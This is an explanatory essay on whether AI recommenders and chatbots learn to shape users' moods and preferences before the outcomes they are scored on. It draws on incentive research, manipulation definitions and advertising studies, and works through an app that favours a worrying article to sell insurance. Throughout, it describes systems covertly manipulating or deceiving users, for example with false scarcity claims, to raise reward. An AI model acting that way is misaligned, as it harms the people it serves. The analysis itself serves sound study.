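# Do AI systems learn to change a person's state before the outcome they are scored on?

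## What shaping a person's state means

Companies score many AI systems on how people react to them, such as whether a reader clicks, a shopper buys or a chatbot user presses thumbs-up. The reaction depends partly on the person's mood, attention, beliefs and preferences at that moment, and the system may have altered these minutes or weeks earlier. State shaping means changing a person's state because the change raises a later score. Researchers study it under several names, including preference manipulation, feedback tampering and auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change that a system's own behaviour causes in its future inputs, such as its users.

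A phone app might pick an article for a reader, whose mood changes as she reads it, and then show her an offer from a shop. The developers record only whether she buys, so her mood isn't part of the score. Advertising researchers have tested whether cheerful readers buy more often. If they do, an article that cheers her up also raises the score, and a process that searches for higher scores could settle on cheerful articles without any developer planning it.

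### Optimizers, rewards and horizons

An optimizer is any process that adjusts a system's behaviour to raise a score. Training is an optimizer. So is building several versions of the app and keeping the one that sells most, or repeatedly running A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions. The measured outcome is the human reaction that the company records and uses as the score, which in the app is the purchase.

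Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from the numerical reward that follows. The system's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines it with four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). In the app, an action is an article or an offer, and the reward arrives when the reader buys.

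The reader is part of the state. Her user state is whatever is true of her just before the measured outcome, and the app has to infer it from traces such as clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models it as an internal state z, whose value at each step depends on its previous value and on the list of items the recommender has just shown. Whoever chooses a policy therefore also chooses, knowingly or not, how users will change. Ordinary engagement metrics assign no value to these changes, so a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

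The standards a person judges by can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* replaces the single reward function with one for each set of preferences the person might come to hold. The same evening on the app can then score badly under the preferences she had when she installed it and well under the ones she has a year later.

The horizon is how far past an action the score still counts towards that action. Reinforcement learning usually controls it with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. For an action at time t, the learner tries to maximise the expected value of

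r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at time t. With γ close to 1, an article gets nearly full credit for a purchase one step later. With γ = 0 every term after the first vanishes, and the article gets no credit for that purchase at all. A learner that trains only on these immediate results is a myopic learner. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that it has no incentive to change its users, because a change in the users can improve only future performance.

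A recommender is the system that picks posts, videos or products for a feed. The company logs what it showed each person and what the person did, and trains a model on those logs to predict how likely each reaction is to each new item. The recommender then ranks the candidates by a weighted combination of the predictions. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the ranking code that X published in 2026 predicts fifteen reactions per post, including favourites, replies, dwell time, blocks and reports. The company logs people's reactions to the new ranking and trains on them again. The period over which reactions count is usually short. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes immediate signals such as clicks as the typical target in industry, and reinforcement learning as a way to include long-term rewards.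 According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one older YouTube recommender trained with reinforcement learning counted reward over 4 to 10 hours.

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to continue text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers then fine-tune the model on examples of ideal responses, give it prompts, rate its responses with several reward signals, and update it to make higher-rated responses more likely. In an April 2025 update, one added signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also tests candidate models on a small number of users before launch, which is a second round of selection based on human reactions. Because users react to few messages, a developer may train a separate model to predict their reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han,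 Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this at Meta with a heart emoji that users attached to about 0.1% of messages. The reward model estimates the probability of a heart from up to ten turns of conversation history, the latest prompt and the new response. Only the new response gets credit for the score, even though earlier turns may have put the user in a good mood. Most chatbot training has a similarly short horizon because it relies on preferences that people express in single interactions, as *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes.

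### Targeting, by-products and shaping

Suppose a reader of the app sees a cheerful travel article, then an offer for a weekend away, and books it. The records would show the same sale regardless of what led the reader to book.

It may be targeting, in which the app reacts to a state the person is already in. In that case, she opened the app in good spirits after a day off, and the app inferred her mood from what she tapped and showed her the weekend offer because people in good spirits book trips. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls the corresponding condition a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in the variable, here her mood.

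By-product influence changes a person's state, but the change plays no part in the system's choice. The app might favour long travel articles because they leave room for an offer halfway down the page, where more readers notice it. The articles also cheer people up, but the app would pick them just as often if they had no effect on mood. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a slower example, in which a recommender that optimizes for immediate enjoyment serves more and more short, stimulating content and its users' attention spans shrink. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) warn in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that a system with no incentive to control some part of a person's state may still affect it systematically, so removing the incentive makes the system safe only where side-effects are unlikely to be bad.

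In state shaping, the system chooses an action because it changes the person's state. The app picks the cheerful article because cheerful articles led, through the reader's mood, to more sales from the offers that followed. The app doesn't need a concept of mood for this to happen, as long as the optimizer favours whatever leads to sales and the articles affect sales through mood. Everitt and colleagues call the matching condition an instrumental control incentive, and they explicitly exclude side effects from it. In their example, a recommender gets more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions, since it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

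Neither behaviour logs nor the score can show which of these classes a case belongs to. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) observes that a person who keeps choosing the same sort of content may be doing so because of an old preference, earlier exposure, or both. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary viewer who watches anything that matches her taste and anything addictive. A recommender that always matches her taste and one that always shows addictive content would get exactly the same score, measured in watch time.

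A tester who measures mood before the article appears can check whether the app's choices vary with mood. Assigning articles at random and measuring mood afterwards shows whether the articles change it. Neither method shows why the app chose an article. Under a test proposed by Ward and colleagues, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have left the garage alone if the money had been certain to arrive anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

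For the app, the test holds the reader's mood after the article at the level the cheerful article would have produced, whichever article she gets, and then trains the app again under that condition. If the retrained app no longer favours cheerful articles, mood was the reason it did before. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a thermostat to show why retraining is needed. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Most trained policies are also fixed, and the adaptation happens in the training process that produced them. Such retraining is feasible in a simulation but much harder with real readers, because nobody can hold their moods fixed.

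| | App's choice follows the mood measured beforehand | Random assignment of articles changes mood | Retraining with later mood held fixed changes the choice of article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Yes | No | No |
| By-product influence | Either | Yes | No |
| State shaping | Either | Yes | Yes |

An app can also mix these cases, for instance by cheering a reader up and then matching the offer to her new mood. Mixed reasons complicate the last column. If the better mood and the better position for the offer would each be enough to make the article the best choice, holding mood fixed doesn't change the choice, even though mood was one of the reasons. Ward and colleagues handle this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, when all are guaranteed together, removes the preference.

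### How shaping relates to manipulation

Philosophers and computer scientists do not agree on a definition of manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions by four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when doing so increases its reward during training. It may still fail to act on that incentive if there is too little data, the training is too short or the model is too weak. A language model can also pick up manipulative ways of talking without being rewarded for them, by imitating human text.

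Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has an inner life. The definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, such as an app showing a manipulative article while trying things at random. They found no consensus on how to measure intent, and the guarantee test is one later attempt to do so.

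State shaping, as defined above, already involves a change in the person that raises the system's score and that happens because it raises the score. The change may or may not be covert or harmful, and that determines whether most people would call it manipulation.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. When a person knows about the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it and coercion if they do not. Some definitions of manipulation depend almost entirely on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. But awareness is hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy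 for manipulation, though one that fails in some cases.

Judging whether a system harmed someone means asking whether they would have been better off without its action, and someone has to decide what "without" means. A user's initial preferences make a poor baseline, since people change anyway and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps a reader informed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Manipulation circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, which is always a process harm. An outcome harm follows only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their detriment. By this standard, an app that lifts a reader's mood so that she looks less carefully at the price does her a process harm even if she enjoys the weekend.

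A tutoring program scored on test results might learn to calm a nervous pupil with a few easy questions before the test, because calm pupils do better. This is fully state shaping, but there is little reason to call it manipulation, since the pupil can know what the easy questions are for, may have asked for them, and benefits from them. Carroll and colleagues use a similar case, a reinforcement learning system that orders maths exercises, to argue against classing all intentional influence as manipulative. Such a system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive.

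Manipulation can also happen without any preparation. The app could skip the article and state in the offer that two rooms remain when the hotel is half empty. Carroll and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues both treat deception as a special case of manipulation. The false claim changes a belief before the purchase, but it does so within the offer, so even a myopic learner gets credit for the sale. Clickbait may work the same way, and Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that such one-step incentives have contributed to its spread. Platforms have looked to long-term metrics partly to reduce clickbait, but a longer horizon lets a recommender influence people gradually over many steps, which is harder to detect.

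## How mood, media context and priming change responses to ads

In the reading app, a cheerful article raises sales only if readers in a good mood respond better to the offer that follows. Many persuaders act as though a good mood helps. Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1991), in *Mood and Persuasion*, give the example of small children who say nice things to their father before asking him for a favour. Advertising researchers have studied the question since the late 1950s, mostly with television. They call the programme, article or web page around an ad its media context, and in a typical experiment they show the same ad in two different contexts. Because the researchers choose the contexts, their results can help show whether a person's state changes the response, but not whether a system would learn to bring that state about.

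### Happy and sad programmes

Goldberg and Gorn (1987), in *Happy and Sad TV Programs*, showed viewers a happy or a sad television programme with either emotional or informational commercials. The happy programme put viewers in a better mood than the sad one did, during both the programme and the commercials. Its viewers also judged the commercials more effective, had more positive thoughts about them and, to some extent, remembered them better. The programme affected viewers' mood more during emotional commercials than during informational ones.

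A student thesis, *The impact of program induced mood on the effectiveness of television advertisements* (1993), compared happy and sad viewers with viewers of a neutral programme, so it could test whether a good mood helped the commercials or a bad mood hurt them. Viewers in a positive mood rated a commercial as more effective than the neutral and negative groups did, and said they were more likely to buy the product. Mood made no difference to how much of the message viewers remembered or what they thought of the product.

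In *Media Engagement in Advertising Research*, a review and meta-analysis, Kwon (2016) counted about 133 theories that could explain these effects. One is that people judge an ad by asking themselves how they feel about it, and mistake a mood left over from the programme for a reaction to the ad. Another is that a good mood brings pleasant memories to mind, which lead people to judge the ad more favourably. But some researchers predict the opposite, because people who feel good may avoid anything that could spoil their mood, and so pay less attention to the ad.

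Kamins, Marks and Skinner (1991), in *Television Commercial Evaluation in the Context of Program Induced Mood*, tested two competing predictions. If a good mood makes everything look better, a sad commercial should do better after a happy programme. If viewers prefer a commercial that fits what they have just been watching, a sad commercial should do better after a sad programme. All the measures favoured the second prediction, but only liking for the commercial and intention to buy gave it statistically significant support. Viewers preferred the happy commercial after a happy programme and the sad commercial after a sad programme.

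Murry, Lastovicka and Singh (1992), in *Feeling and Liking Responses to Television Programs*, asked whether mood was responsible for differences in how viewers responded to ads. People often enjoy programmes that make them sad, and earlier experiments had not separated how a programme made people feel from how much they enjoyed it. The researchers randomly assigned 203 psychology students to watch positive programmes such as *Cheers*, negative ones such as the film *Brian's Song*, or neutral ones. Each video ended with five commercials. The students then read 60 neutral sentences, which brought their moods to about the same level, before they rated the ads and brands.

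The mood of the programme made no statistically reliable difference to either rating. Attitudes to the first ad in the break averaged 17.0 after negative programmes, 15.8 after positive ones and 15.2 after neutral ones. How much the students liked the programme mattered slightly, accounting for about 3% of the variation in attitudes to the ad and about 3% of the variation in attitudes to the brand. They liked the sad programmes almost as much as the happy ones but liked the neutral ones much less, which may be why ads did worst after neutral programmes.

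The researchers measured students' liking for the programme but did not manipulate it, so students who enjoyed the programme may simply have been readier to enjoy the ads as well. The experiment is also a limited guide to apps, because the neutral sentences removed any influence of mood at the moment of judging and left only its influence while the ads were playing. In an app, a reader who sees an offer straight after an article decides while still in the mood the article created.

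Which explanation is right makes little difference to an optimizer, because enjoyment is also part of the user's state. If enjoyment caused the sales, the app would drift towards showing enjoyable articles, whether happy or sad.

### Attention and energy

Mood also affects how carefully people think about a message, but experiments disagree on the direction. *Mood and persuasion* (Bless, Bohner and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 162 female university students. In the first, students were given a message that went against their views. Sad students changed their minds only when the arguments were strong. Happy students found weak arguments as persuasive as strong ones, unless the experimenters told them to pay attention to the content. In the second experiment, a distracting task removed the advantage of strong arguments among students in a bad mood, which suggests that they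 weighed the arguments when they were not distracted. *Affect and persuasion* also reports that a positive mood made people less motivated to examine a message systematically.

Aylesworth and MacKenzie (1998), in *Context is Key*, found the reverse with television. Their viewers processed ads less systematically after programmes that put them in a negative mood. This may be because people are still thinking about a sad programme when the commercials start. Several of the theories Kwon lists are based on the idea that people have limited mental capacity, so those absorbed in a programme have less left for the ad.

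The disagreement matters because careful reading helps strong offers and hurts weak ones. If Bless and colleagues are right about the app's readers, cheerful articles would mainly help weak offers, by making people look less closely at the price. If Aylesworth and MacKenzie are right, a gloomy article could have the same effect.

Moods also differ in energy, and both pleasant and unpleasant moods can be low-energy. Puccinelli, Wilcox and Grewal (2015), in *Consumers' Response to Commercials*, note that earlier studies, including Coulter (1998) and Goldberg and Gorn, found that people liked and recalled commercials better after programmes that induced positive emotions. They suspected that low-energy states such as sadness, relaxation and contentment would make lively commercials hard to watch, and tested this in six studies.

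In the first study, participants used the streaming service Hulu to watch about seven minutes of a documentary on the September 11 attacks, then rated the commercial that followed. Among the 186 people in the analysis, livelier commercials were harder to watch, but only above about 5.2 on a seven-point energy scale. Everyone saw the same sad film and Hulu supplied the commercials, so the study could not separate the effect of sadness from other differences between the ads.

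The later studies had comparison groups. In one, 142 members of an online panel watched either a clip from *The Champ*, in which a boy cries over a death, or part of a documentary about Albert Einstein. They then saw one of two 30-second insurance commercials and could stop whenever they liked. Viewers in a pretest had liked the two commercials about equally, but one was much livelier. People who had seen the sad clip watched the lively commercial for 24.5 seconds on average, compared with 27.8 seconds for those who had seen the documentary. Viewing times for the calmer commercial did not differ reliably. The same pattern appeared among 108 people with two public announcements about methamphetamine, so it did not depend on the commercial being cheerful.

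In another study, Puccinelli and colleagues tested the effect of pleasant moods by asking 203 people to write about a time they felt relaxed, a time they felt excited, or a typical day. The relaxed group watched a lively commercial for 23.6 seconds, while the other two groups watched it for about 28. The relaxed group watched a calmer commercial for 28.3 seconds, slightly longer than the others, though the difference was not reliable. Relaxation, though pleasant, made people watch less of one ad and made little difference to the other.

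The effect also depended on the viewer. In a study of 160 people, sadness and contentment made people watch a lively commercial for less time, but only if they did not much enjoy effortful thinking. This would be another reason for an app to treat the two groups differently, if it could tell them apart.

Puccinelli and colleagues report that people in low-energy moods respond 47% more unfavourably to lively commercials. That figure comes from the ratio of two hypothetical success rates, 59.5% and 40.5%, which a standard conversion derives from an average effect of .19. In the insurance study, actual viewing time was 12% lower in the sad group and 16% lower in the relaxed group.

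### How long the influence lasts

Most of these effects seem to fade within a commercial break. In the experiment by Murry and colleagues, an involving ad at the start of the break scored 18.5 among students who liked the programme and 15.5 among those who liked it less. By the fifth ad, the gap had disappeared. Scores after less-liked programmes had risen, which suggests that disliking the programme had lowered the first ad's score.

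Hunt, Ow and colleagues, in *Extending Media Context Effects*, followed the same process second by second. They recorded viewers in four countries with sensors that detect small changes in the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with emotional arousal. Viewers also reported how pleasant their feelings were. When arousal and pleasantness were higher during a programme, they also tended to be higher during the ads that followed, though the link was weaker for ads later in the break. The ads also affected how viewers responded to the programme when it resumed. On the app, an offer could likewise change how a reader responds to the next article. But higher arousal doesn't necessarily lead to a purchase.

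*The impact of commercial break position on advertising effectiveness* (2011) compared three breaks within positive and negative programmes, and found that a break's position affected ad performance more than mood did. Ads in the earlier breaks generally worked better. An app that tried out different sequences might therefore improve sales by showing its offers earlier, and any change in readers' moods would be a side effect.

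If an article's influence lasts for only one or two offers, a system could use it by planning one or two steps ahead. The system would need to plan further ahead to use influence on beliefs or habits.

### Average effects across studies

Kwon searched for work published between 1960 and 2013 and found 136 independent studies with usable numbers. The studies relate about 70 kinds of context, from humour and suspense to the prestige of a magazine, to about 15 measures of how well an ad worked. After Kwon adjusted the figures upwards for unreliable measurement, the average correlation was .11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1% of the variation in responses.

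The 925 effects behind this average varied widely, and a third were negative. Kwon estimated that 97% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Some of the negative signs mean little, because a comparison such as sitcom against drama has no natural positive side, but those for violent and sexual programmes are meaningful. Their average correlations with ad effectiveness were −.24 and −.45, compared with .16 for positive programmes.

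| Results included | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All | .11 |
| Experiments | .08 |
| Non-experimental studies | .23 |
| College students | .06 |
| Other adults | .20 |
| Television | .08 |
| Websites | .27 |

The gap between experiments and other studies is the most important one for state shaping. A survey may find that people who love a magazine also like its ads, but tastes they already had may explain both. A publisher could use that correlation to target ads, but it does not show that getting other people to love the magazine would make them like the ads. Random assignment removes this problem, so the experiments' smaller figure of .08 is the better guide to what changing someone's context would do.

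The experiments found weak effects partly because many participants were students. In the experiments, the average effect was .06 for college students and .13 for other adults, who are more likely to be the intended audience of a programme or magazine. More than half of all the effects came from students. Real audiences, watching what they chose to watch, may react more strongly than students in a laboratory.

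Websites also stand out, with an average of .26 when only experiments are counted. A website is more like the app than television is, but this average covers many features of a site, so it can't be taken as the effect of mood. Kwon also treated several results from each study as independent, so all these averages are less precise than their narrow margins of error suggest.

*Putting Things into Context* (Kwon, Nyilasy and colleagues, 2021), a later meta-analysis, looked only at attitudes and intentions to buy. It combined 597 effects from 96 studies with 139,233 participants. People's involvement with the medium, absorption in it and trust in it had the stronger influences. A match between the content and the ad, the objective feature researchers had studied most, had a very weak influence. A related analysis of 75 studies, *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Media Context on Ad Attitudes*,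 described the overall correlation with attitudes as moderate and positive, but also found that the effect varied with the kind of context.

Very little of this evidence concerns what people did, and an ad can be well liked or well remembered without leading to any sales. Of the 1,248 results in Kwon's full collection, 503 measured recall or recognition of an ad, 363 measured attitudes to the ad or brand, and 122 measured what people said they intended to buy. Only nine fell into a category for other behaviour.

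### Priming

Priming means exposing someone to a word, image or topic that makes a related idea easier to bring to mind, so that the idea affects a later response. It can work without changing the person's mood. As Kwon reports, Yi (1990) proposed that the same magazine ad for a large car would make readers think of safety if it appeared beside an article about safety, and of heavy fuel use if it appeared beside an article about oil.

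In *When Web Pages Influence Choice*, Mandel and Johnson (2002) varied the background of an online shop where participants chose between a more comfortable sofa and a cheaper one. Participants gave more weight to comfort when the background showed clouds and more weight to price when it showed coins. If this works reliably, an app could change which offer people choose by changing its background.

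Other researchers claimed that priming had much broader effects. In 1996, Bargh, Chen and Burrows had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age, and reported that these students then walked more slowly down a corridor. Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment, timing the walk with infrared sensors, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, participants slowed down only when the experimenters had been led to expect it. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 psychological effects on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Most of the effects replicated, but priming people with a flag or images of money had almost no effect on their attitudes.

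Meta-analyses have not fully settled the dispute. In *From Primed Concepts to Action*, Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 133 studies in which people saw words linked to an action or goal. The average effect on behaviour was about a third of a standard deviation, and the researchers thought that selective publication had inflated it only slightly. Effects were larger when people valued the goal. Lodder and colleagues (2019) found a similar average across 246 experiments in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Money Priming*, but their tests pointed to publication bias. The effect was close to zero in the preregistered experiments, where researchers commit to their methods and analyses in advance.

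Some kinds of priming have much stronger evidence. People recognise a word such as "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", and laboratories reproduce this easily. Yi's car ad relies on a similar process, because the article makes one meaning of an ambiguous ad come to mind more easily. That makes it more believable than the claim that a few words can change how someone walks, though reacting faster to a word is very different from buying a different product. The evidence for goal priming is somewhere in between, and it is strongest for goals that people already care about.

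This affects how much weight to put on the last study by Puccinelli and colleagues. They had 134 people write about something that had made them sad or angry, then showed them a sponsor's message for either "Action Energy" or "Organic Farms", followed by a lively credit card commercial. After the "Organic Farms" message, 73.5% of the sad group could later name the advertiser, compared with 90.9% of the angry group. After the "Action Energy" message, recall in the sad group was 92.3%. The researchers concluded that priming sad viewers for action motivates them to follow a demanding ad. But each condition had only about 33 people, so the difference between 73.5% and 92.3% reflects only a few people's answers, and primes of this type have a poor record in larger replications.

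### Placing ads by predicted emotion

Companies already use the link between emotion and advertising. In 2018 The New York Times began selling ad placements based on the emotions a model predicted its articles would evoke. *Context Matters* (Hoffman and Liebman, 2018) presented research on programme emotions and ads on behalf of the consultancy Magid and the broadcaster NBCUniversal, which sells advertising time.

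This is targeting, because the reader's mood would be the same if the page carried no ads. Editors choose the articles for their own reasons, a model predicts how readers will feel, and the publisher selects an ad to suit the predicted mood. Puccinelli and colleagues give advertisers similar advice when they recommend keeping lively commercials out of sad dramas.

A system could use the same predictions to shape a reader's mood if the ad were chosen before the article. Suppose a publisher has already sold the ad and lets an automated system choose the article above it, scoring the system on ad clicks. The system could then use the same emotion model to choose an article for the mood it produces, raising its score without changing the ad.

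It is less clear how profitable it is to match ads to their context. The Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, concluded from a literature search that matching an ad to its context can strengthen the ad's impact and make people less likely to avoid it. It also called for more research on whether the return justifies the cost. A small effect may be worthwhile for a publisher that can get it for free by swapping two ads, but may not be for an advertiser that has to pay extra for every placement.

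### Fixed rules and adaptive learners

The other experiments suggest that a rule to make people happy first would often fail, although a developer who had read only Goldberg and Gorn might write one into the app.

| Mood or programme | Ad or message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Happy rather than sad programme | Happy commercial | Better liked, higher intention to buy (Kamins and colleagues) |
| Happy rather than sad programme | Sad commercial | Less liked, lower intention to buy (Kamins and colleagues) |
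| Relaxed rather than neutral | Lively commercial | 4.5 seconds less viewing (Puccinelli and colleagues) |
| Relaxed rather than neutral | Calmer commercial | No reliable difference (Puccinelli and colleagues) |
| Happy mood | Weak arguments | As persuasive as strong ones (Bless and colleagues) |
| Sad mood | Weak arguments | Not persuasive (Bless and colleagues) |

Suppose an app shows each reader an article and then an offer, and that half the offers are lively and half are quiet. After a neutral article, 2% of readers buy, whichever kind of offer they see. After a cheerful article, 2.2% buy the lively offers and 1.8% buy the quiet ones. A calm article does the opposite. An app that always shows the cheerful article first sells to 2% of readers on average, the same as with neutral articles. An app that learns to match the article to the offer sells to 2.2%, a tenth more.

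An analyst who averaged over all the offers would conclude that cheerful articles have no effect on sales. So a weak average effect in the advertising literature does not rule out useful effects in particular cases, and there may be many such cases, since a third of the results are negative. But a system might not be able to find them. Some of the variation comes from differences between laboratories, measures and samples, which an app could not use.

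The app would need three things to learn the better policy: data on which offer comes next when it chooses the article, a way to credit the article for the later sale, and enough readers to detect two extra sales per thousand. If it then chose calm articles before quiet offers because that order sold more, it would be shaping readers' moods even though it had no single target mood.

Such an app would also avoid some of the weaknesses of the research, because it would measure purchases by its own customers. Most of the experiments measured students' stated opinions or memories. Even the experiment in which Facebook altered the emotional tone of people's feeds tracked the words they later posted but not their spending. The published studies give good reason to think that a person's state can change how she responds to an ad, but almost no basis for estimating how many extra sales a company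 could get by changing that state first.

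## When an optimizer has a reason to shape state

This example uses invented numbers because the sales figures are missing. Suppose the reading app can open with a calm article about gardens or a worrying one about storm damage, and then offers every reader the same home insurance. Each purchase is worth 5 to the company. The garden article earns 0.30 per reader in clicks, and 4% of its readers then buy. The storm article earns 0.25 per reader in clicks, and 6% of its readers buy. The app got these figures by assigning the articles at random, and the extra sales come entirely from the worry that the storm article leaves in its readers.

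An article's score is its clicks plus γ times the expected value of the purchase one step later.

| | Calm article | Anxious article |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Expected value of the purchase | 4% × 5 = 0.20 | 6% × 5 = 0.30 |
| Score with γ = 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Score with γ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score with γ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The anxious article scores higher when γ × 0.10, the discounted gain in sales, is more than the 0.05 lost in clicks, which happens when γ is above 0.5. A myopic learner therefore shows the calm article and a learner that counts the purchase in full shows the anxious one, even though their readers are the same.

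This threshold rises with the delay between the article and the offer. If the offer comes two steps after the article, the purchase is weighted by γ², so γ has to exceed about 0.71. If it comes ten steps after, γ has to exceed about 0.93. A lasting effect lowers the threshold. If the first offer comes one step after the article, and the worry raises sales by the same amount at a second offer one step later, a γ of 0.37 is enough.

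The optimizer has to estimate these rates from what readers do. An ordinary A/B test that catches a real difference 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time needs about 1,860 readers per article to tell 4% from 6%. Finding out that the anxious article is better overall takes more readers, because with γ = 1 the gap in total score is 0.05, half the gap in sales. Halving the gap quadruples the number of readers needed, to about 7,400 per article, even if clicks don't vary at all.

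If worry raised the purchase rate only from 4.0% to 4.2%, the test would need about 154,000 readers per article. The extra sales would be worth 0.01 per reader, which is less than the value of the lost clicks at any γ. But if both articles earned the same from clicks, that 0.01 would make the anxious article the better choice. An app with a million readers a day could run the test in a day, while a small shop might never have enough readers. Training adjusts the policy a little after each batch of data, whether or not the difference is statistically significant, so the policy can drift towards the anxious article on weaker evidence than the test requires, or away from it by chance.

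### Paths that run through the reader

A causal influence diagram shows where such an incentive could come from without any numbers. It is a graph with one kind of node for the system's decisions, another for its rewards and a third for everything else. Arrows stand for causal influence, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the system can observe when it decides. The app's diagram has two routes from the decision to the reward:

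article → clicks → reward

article → worry → purchase → reward

Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Let U be the total reward, X a variable such as worry, and o what the system observes before it acts. U_{X_d} is the reward the system would get if it acted as usual but X took the value that some other action d would have given it. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

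E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

With γ = 1, the app's best policy shows the anxious article and scores 0.55 on average. If the article and its clicks stayed the same but readers had the level of worry they would have had after the calm article, the score would fall to 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, so the app has an incentive to influence readers' worry. The difference of 0.10 is the mediated effect, the part of the article's effect that passes through the reader's state.

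An incentive in this sense can exist even when the best policy leaves readers calm. With γ = 0.3, the calm article scores highest, at 0.36. The app would score 0.39 if it could keep the calm article's clicks and add the storm article's worry, so it has an incentive to make readers worried. But the storm article gets too few clicks to score higher than the calm one. An instrumental control incentive is therefore not enough for state shaping.

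Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. Even with such a path, the incentive depends on the numbers. If 4% of readers bought after either article, the path would still be in the diagram, but the app would gain nothing by changing how worried readers are. Setting γ to 0 removes the arrow from purchase to reward, which breaks the only path through worry.

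*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains the same condition in two parts. An optimizer has an incentive to control something if it can influence it and if doing so helps it reach its goal. The paper's example is a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance and attendance affects results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects results, but the lecturer can't influence it. An earlier definition ignored ability, so under it a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once.

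In these diagrams, targeting is an arrow that runs the other way, from the person's state to the decision. The lecturer can base the decision on the number of graduate students in the class without changing that number. Everitt and colleagues' diagram of a recommender has two nodes for the user's opinions, one for before the posts and one for after. The recommender can respond to the earlier opinions but can't change them, while it may have an incentive to control the later ones.

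Leaving worry out of the reward function doesn't remove the incentive to influence it, since the app's reward never included it. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about any delicate state, meaning a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The incentive remains as long as that part affects something the system is rewarded for, so their remedy changes which causal paths count in training.

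The diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is, so a path worth 0.10 per reader looks the same as one worth a millionth of that. Drawing one also requires knowing the causal structure. The arrow from purchase to reward is known because the company wrote the scoring rule, but the arrow from article to worry is a claim about people that needs the kind of evidence advertising researchers collect.

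### Why the reader belongs to the environment

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) argue in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that an app that changes its readers isn't tampering with its own reward function, even though readers' reactions decide whether an article earns anything. In a recommender, the reward function is an explicit rule that turns recorded events such as clicks into numbers, and no recommendation changes the rule. An insurance sale is worth 5 both before and after a reader sees the storm article. The article changes the chance of a sale, which is part of the transition function.

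They also argue that the model needs a hidden variable for the user's interests. Two students might each click on the same three articles about student politics, one because friends appeared in the photos and the other out of an interest in politics. The recommender has identical records for both, yet the second student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The students' interests affect their later clicks but don't appear in the records. Because reading can change those interests, a recommendation can influence the clicks recorded at a later step, and therefore the reward.

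The classification affects which remedies are available. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that the correct reward settings don't depend on what the system does, so that the system can estimate them. A reader's interests do depend on what the system does, because reading what it recommends changes them. These remedies also require that the hidden settings have no effect on later states, but a recommender can only learn if people's interests affect what they click.

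### When the reader's own standards change

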